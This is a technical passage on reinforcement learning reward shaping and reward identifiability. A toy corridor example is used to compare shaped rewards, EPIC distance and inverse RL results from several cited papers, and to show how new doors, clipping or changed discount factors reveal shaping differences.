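In the corridor, suppose every step into G gives 1, wherever the agent comes from, and the user gives the four states equal weight. The standard form is then 0.75 for a step into G and −0.25 for every other step. All four training rewards in the corridor table give the same numbers if we calculate each shaping term for every pair of states. But if the user gives G a weight of 0.7 and the other states 0.1 each, the numbers become 0.3 and −0.7. Because the numbers depend on the user's weights, the −0.25 doesn't mean the designer wanted to punish the agent for picking up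 the key.

If the EPIC distance D between two rewards is small, an agent trained perfectly on one is guaranteed to lose little by the standard of the other, even in an environment with different transitions. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward and K, which is at least 1, measures how well the user's sample of steps covers what the agents do. With γ = 0.9 and K = ‖R‖ = 1, D must be below 0.00625 to guarantee a loss below 1.

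The formula also needs rewards for steps that can't happen, such as a jump from A to C. Gleave and colleagues include them on purpose, because such a step might become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this is risky for a learned reward, because a network's output may be inaccurate for steps unlike any in its training data. *STARC* (2023) describes a family of standard forms, including ones that pick the smallest reward by some measure of size.

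Economists often settle the question with an anchor, an action whose reward they assume they know in every state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces this to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and shows that a standard economic model of choice over time has the same equations as inverse reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus. In the corridor, the anchor could be that staying gives 0. Staying at B lowers the agent's return by 0.09. If that loss comes only from a one-step delay, which takes away a tenth of the value, then B must be worth 0.9. This is wrong for the agent trained with Φ(B) = 0.5, which received −0.05 for staying at B and whose critic valued B at 0.4. The anchor happens to recover the designer's original reward because that reward gave nothing for staying.

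Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, look for the version of a reward function that is easiest for a person to understand. They train a potential that makes the shaped reward either as sparse as possible, with most steps close to zero, or as smooth as possible from one step to the next. In a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 on a single goal square, they added shaping based on the distance to the goal, its negative, or random numbers. In each case, their method recovered something close to the original reward.

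The corridor shows how much this depends on the measure of simplicity. Counting non-zero rewards would favour the single reward for entering G. But a count has no useful gradient for gradient descent, so Jenner and Gleave use the average absolute size of the rewards or a similar measure. Over the corridor's six actions, the absolute sizes add up to 1 for the unshaped reward and to 0.081 + 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.271 for the version with Φ = V*. No other potential gives a lower total. The method would therefore show small penalties for wrong moves and remove the reward for entering G. In the larger grid, such penalties would apply to hundreds of wrong moves, which probably explains why the method favoured the goal-square reward there.

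Jenner and Gleave also tried their method on learned rewards, including some from AIRL. The AIRL rewards stayed far from the true reward under every potential they found, which suggests that AIRL had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward. They didn't test the state-only version, because their grid rewards had a separate number for every transition. The result still shows that simplification can help find errors, since if no potential makes a learned reward look sensible, the part that still doesn't make sense is likely to be a real error.

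### A new door

So far, the corridor has had only one route to G. Now someone opens a door that leads straight from A to G. Entering G still gives a reward of 1, so for an agent that wants only G, the door is worth 1 and going forward is worth 0.81, and the agent takes the door.

An agent with a fixed shaping potential does the same. Its shaping term lowers the values of both options by Φ(A), so the door is still worth 0.19 more than walking to the key. For the agent whose critic outputs 5 at B, the door is worth 0.19 and walking to the key is worth 0, because the reward of −4.5 for entering B cancels B's discounted value of 0.9 × 5. By the shaping theorem, adding doors, walls or shortcuts will not distinguish rewards that differ only by a potential, as long as γ stays the same.

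An agent that treats the old values as ends behaves differently. Suppose its reward for each step is the old V of the state it reaches. Entering B gives 0.9 and entering G gives 0, so it ignores the door and walks to B. In the old corridor, this agent would have gone from A to B to C like the others, then stayed at C, where V is highest. An observer couldn't have told it apart from the others by its first two steps there, but can do so from its first step when the door is present.

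The short-sighted agent in the earlier table of discount factors had γ = 0 and rewards of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for going forward from A, B and C. It takes the door if the reward of 1 is for entering G by any route, but walks to B if that reward is only for the step from C. We can't determine which from the old action values, because they don't cover the door, which didn't exist then.

The shaped agents also need a shaping term calculated from the state they actually reach. Fu and colleagues give a case where it isn't, in which the reward depends on the state and the action and already includes the shaping for the old next state. Suppose the training reward that put 5 at B is stored as one number per action, and "forward" from A now leads directly to C. The stored reward for that action is still −4.5, but the agent never receives the 5 for leaving B. Staying at A forever loses only 0.81, so the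 agent stays there.

This probably explains why the action-dependent rewards failed in the changed maze. Fu and colleagues also state a theorem that a reward must depend on state alone to give the right behaviour under all transition probabilities. As worded, the theorem can't be right, because Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem shows that the behaviour stays right when a shaping term that depends on the actual next state is added to such a reward.

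### A new discount factor

Changing the discount factor γ can separate rewards that no change of environment can separate. The potential added on arrival in a state cancels with the potential subtracted on the next step only if the agent uses the designer's discount factor of 0.9. If we keep the same training reward but train an agent with a discount factor of 0.4, every arrival in a state s' leaves an extra (0.9 − 0.4)Φ(s'), which acts as a real reward.

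| Training reward | Staying minus going forward at B, γ = 0.9 | The same, γ = 0.4 | Where the agent ends up, γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −0.09 | −0.24 | G |
| Φ(B) = 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.017 | B |
| Φ = V* | −0.09 | −0.09 | G |
| Φ = V* − U | −0.09 | −2.59 | A |

With Φ(B) = 0.5, the agent now gets 0.25 for each step that ends at B. Staying there forever adds up to 0.417, slightly more than the 0.4 that the prize is worth from B, so the agent keeps its key and never opens the door. In the last row, the agent would lose 4.5 by entering B, for a reward of 5 that is now worth only 2, so it never leaves A.

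The unshaped agent and the one with Φ = V* both still walk to G, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from their routes alone. Only noisy choices, like those of a Boltzmann-rational agent, would reveal that one agent loses 0.24 by staying at B and the other loses 0.09.

The test works only if the training reward stays fixed. If a designer changed γ to 0.4 and also recalculated the shaping term with 0.4, the potential terms would cancel again.

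### Identifying a reward from two agents

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch turned this into a general result. Suppose two agents have the same reward and the same entropy bonus but different discount factors or transition probabilities, and an observer knows both policies and both settings. The observer can then recover the reward up to a constant if the two settings are "value-distinguishing", meaning that no pair of non-constant potentials, one for each setting, changes each action's expected reward by the same amount in both settings. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if such a pair existed, the shaped reward would fit everything the observer had seen.

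State C illustrates the calculation, again without the entropy bonus. Let x be the reward for going forward and y the reward for staying. Going forward is worth x and staying once is worth y + γx, so the gap between them is x(1 − γ) − y. In the unshaped corridor, the gap estimated from noisy choices would be 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.6 at γ = 0.4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.5x = 0.5, so x = 1 and y = 0. With Φ = V*, the gap would be 0.1 at both values of γ, which gives x = 0 and y = −0.1.

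The same approach works for the whole corridor, because the second agent's choices determine the three numbers that the first agent's choices leave undetermined. Even the constant is fixed there, because the value at G must be 0.

But the result depends on how far apart the two agents' discount factors are. Suppose the observer's estimate of one cost is off by 0.005. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, x is off by 0.01, but with 0.9 and 0.89, it is off by 0.5. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, since real observers have to estimate policies from limited data. The actions also have to lead to different states. If the agent ended up in the same next state whatever it did, an observer could learn nothing from its choices about the value of later states, at any discount factor.

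*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the analysis to three experts and gives exact conditions, including those for two experts in the same environment who differ only in how they discount.

The claim that different environments can also identify the reward is compatible with the new-door test because the two differ in what the reward may depend on. Cao and colleagues assume a reward for each state and action that stays the same in both environments. If "forward" from A leads to B in one environment and to C in the other, a potential can fit both agents only if it is equal at B and C, which removes one of the three free numbers. If the reward may also depend on the next state, as a shaping term does, then the reward for going from A to C is a new unknown and the observer gains nothing from the second environment. Skalse and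 Abate note that Cao and colleagues leave out rewards of this kind.

A known deadline can take the place of a second agent. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify one agent's reward, up to a constant, from how its policy changes as a fixed number of steps runs out. This works if the reward for each action doesn't change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the agent's possible routes are varied enough. With one step left, only the immediate reward counts. At C, the preference for going forward would then be 1 for the unshaped agent and 0.1 for the agent with Φ = V*.

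Recent work tries to make such methods practical. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first observe experts in each available environment in turn, then choose the environments that should most reduce their uncertainty about the reward. They report that this approach needs significantly fewer demonstrations, and the rate in their guarantee doesn't depend on how many environments are available. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies using a learned reward under new transitions or a new discount factor, and notes that the reward is defined only after someone has fixed a normalisation, such as an anchor.

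Like the inverse Bellman step, all these methods recover the training reward as a single total, including any shaping.

### Does a difference that never shows in behaviour matter?

For a fixed discount factor, someone could reasonably object that two rewards describe the same goal if they lead to the same best actions in every possible environment, so asking which one the agent really has is meaningless. Anyone who only wants to predict a well-trained agent can use either reward.

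The objection doesn't cover differences that haven't yet affected behavior. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both choose A, but if A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. A potential can't cause this kind of surprise, but it does cause trouble when people use the numbers for something other than choosing the agent's best action.

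One such use is reading the size or location of a reward as a goal. An auditor who sees a reward of 5 for leaving B with the key, or a critic's value of 5 at B, may expect the agent to go out of its way for the key. This prediction fails with the new door. The potential changed the auditor's forecast without ever affecting the agent's behaviour.

Reusing the reward can also reveal the difference, as it did when "forward" from A led to C and the stored reward kept the agent at A. Even routine processing can reveal it. Developers of game-playing agents often clip rewards to between −1 and 1. Clipping leaves the unshaped corridor reward unchanged, but it turns the −4.5 for entering B into −1 and the 5 for leaving B into 1. Staying at B still gives 0.41 per step, which adds up to 4.1, so the new agent fetches the key and then stays at B, holding it.

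The last case is a change of discount factor, which a developer might make simply to speed up training. At γ = 0.9, all four training rewards produce the same walk to G. At γ = 0.4, one produces an agent that never puts down its key, and another produces an agent that never leaves A.
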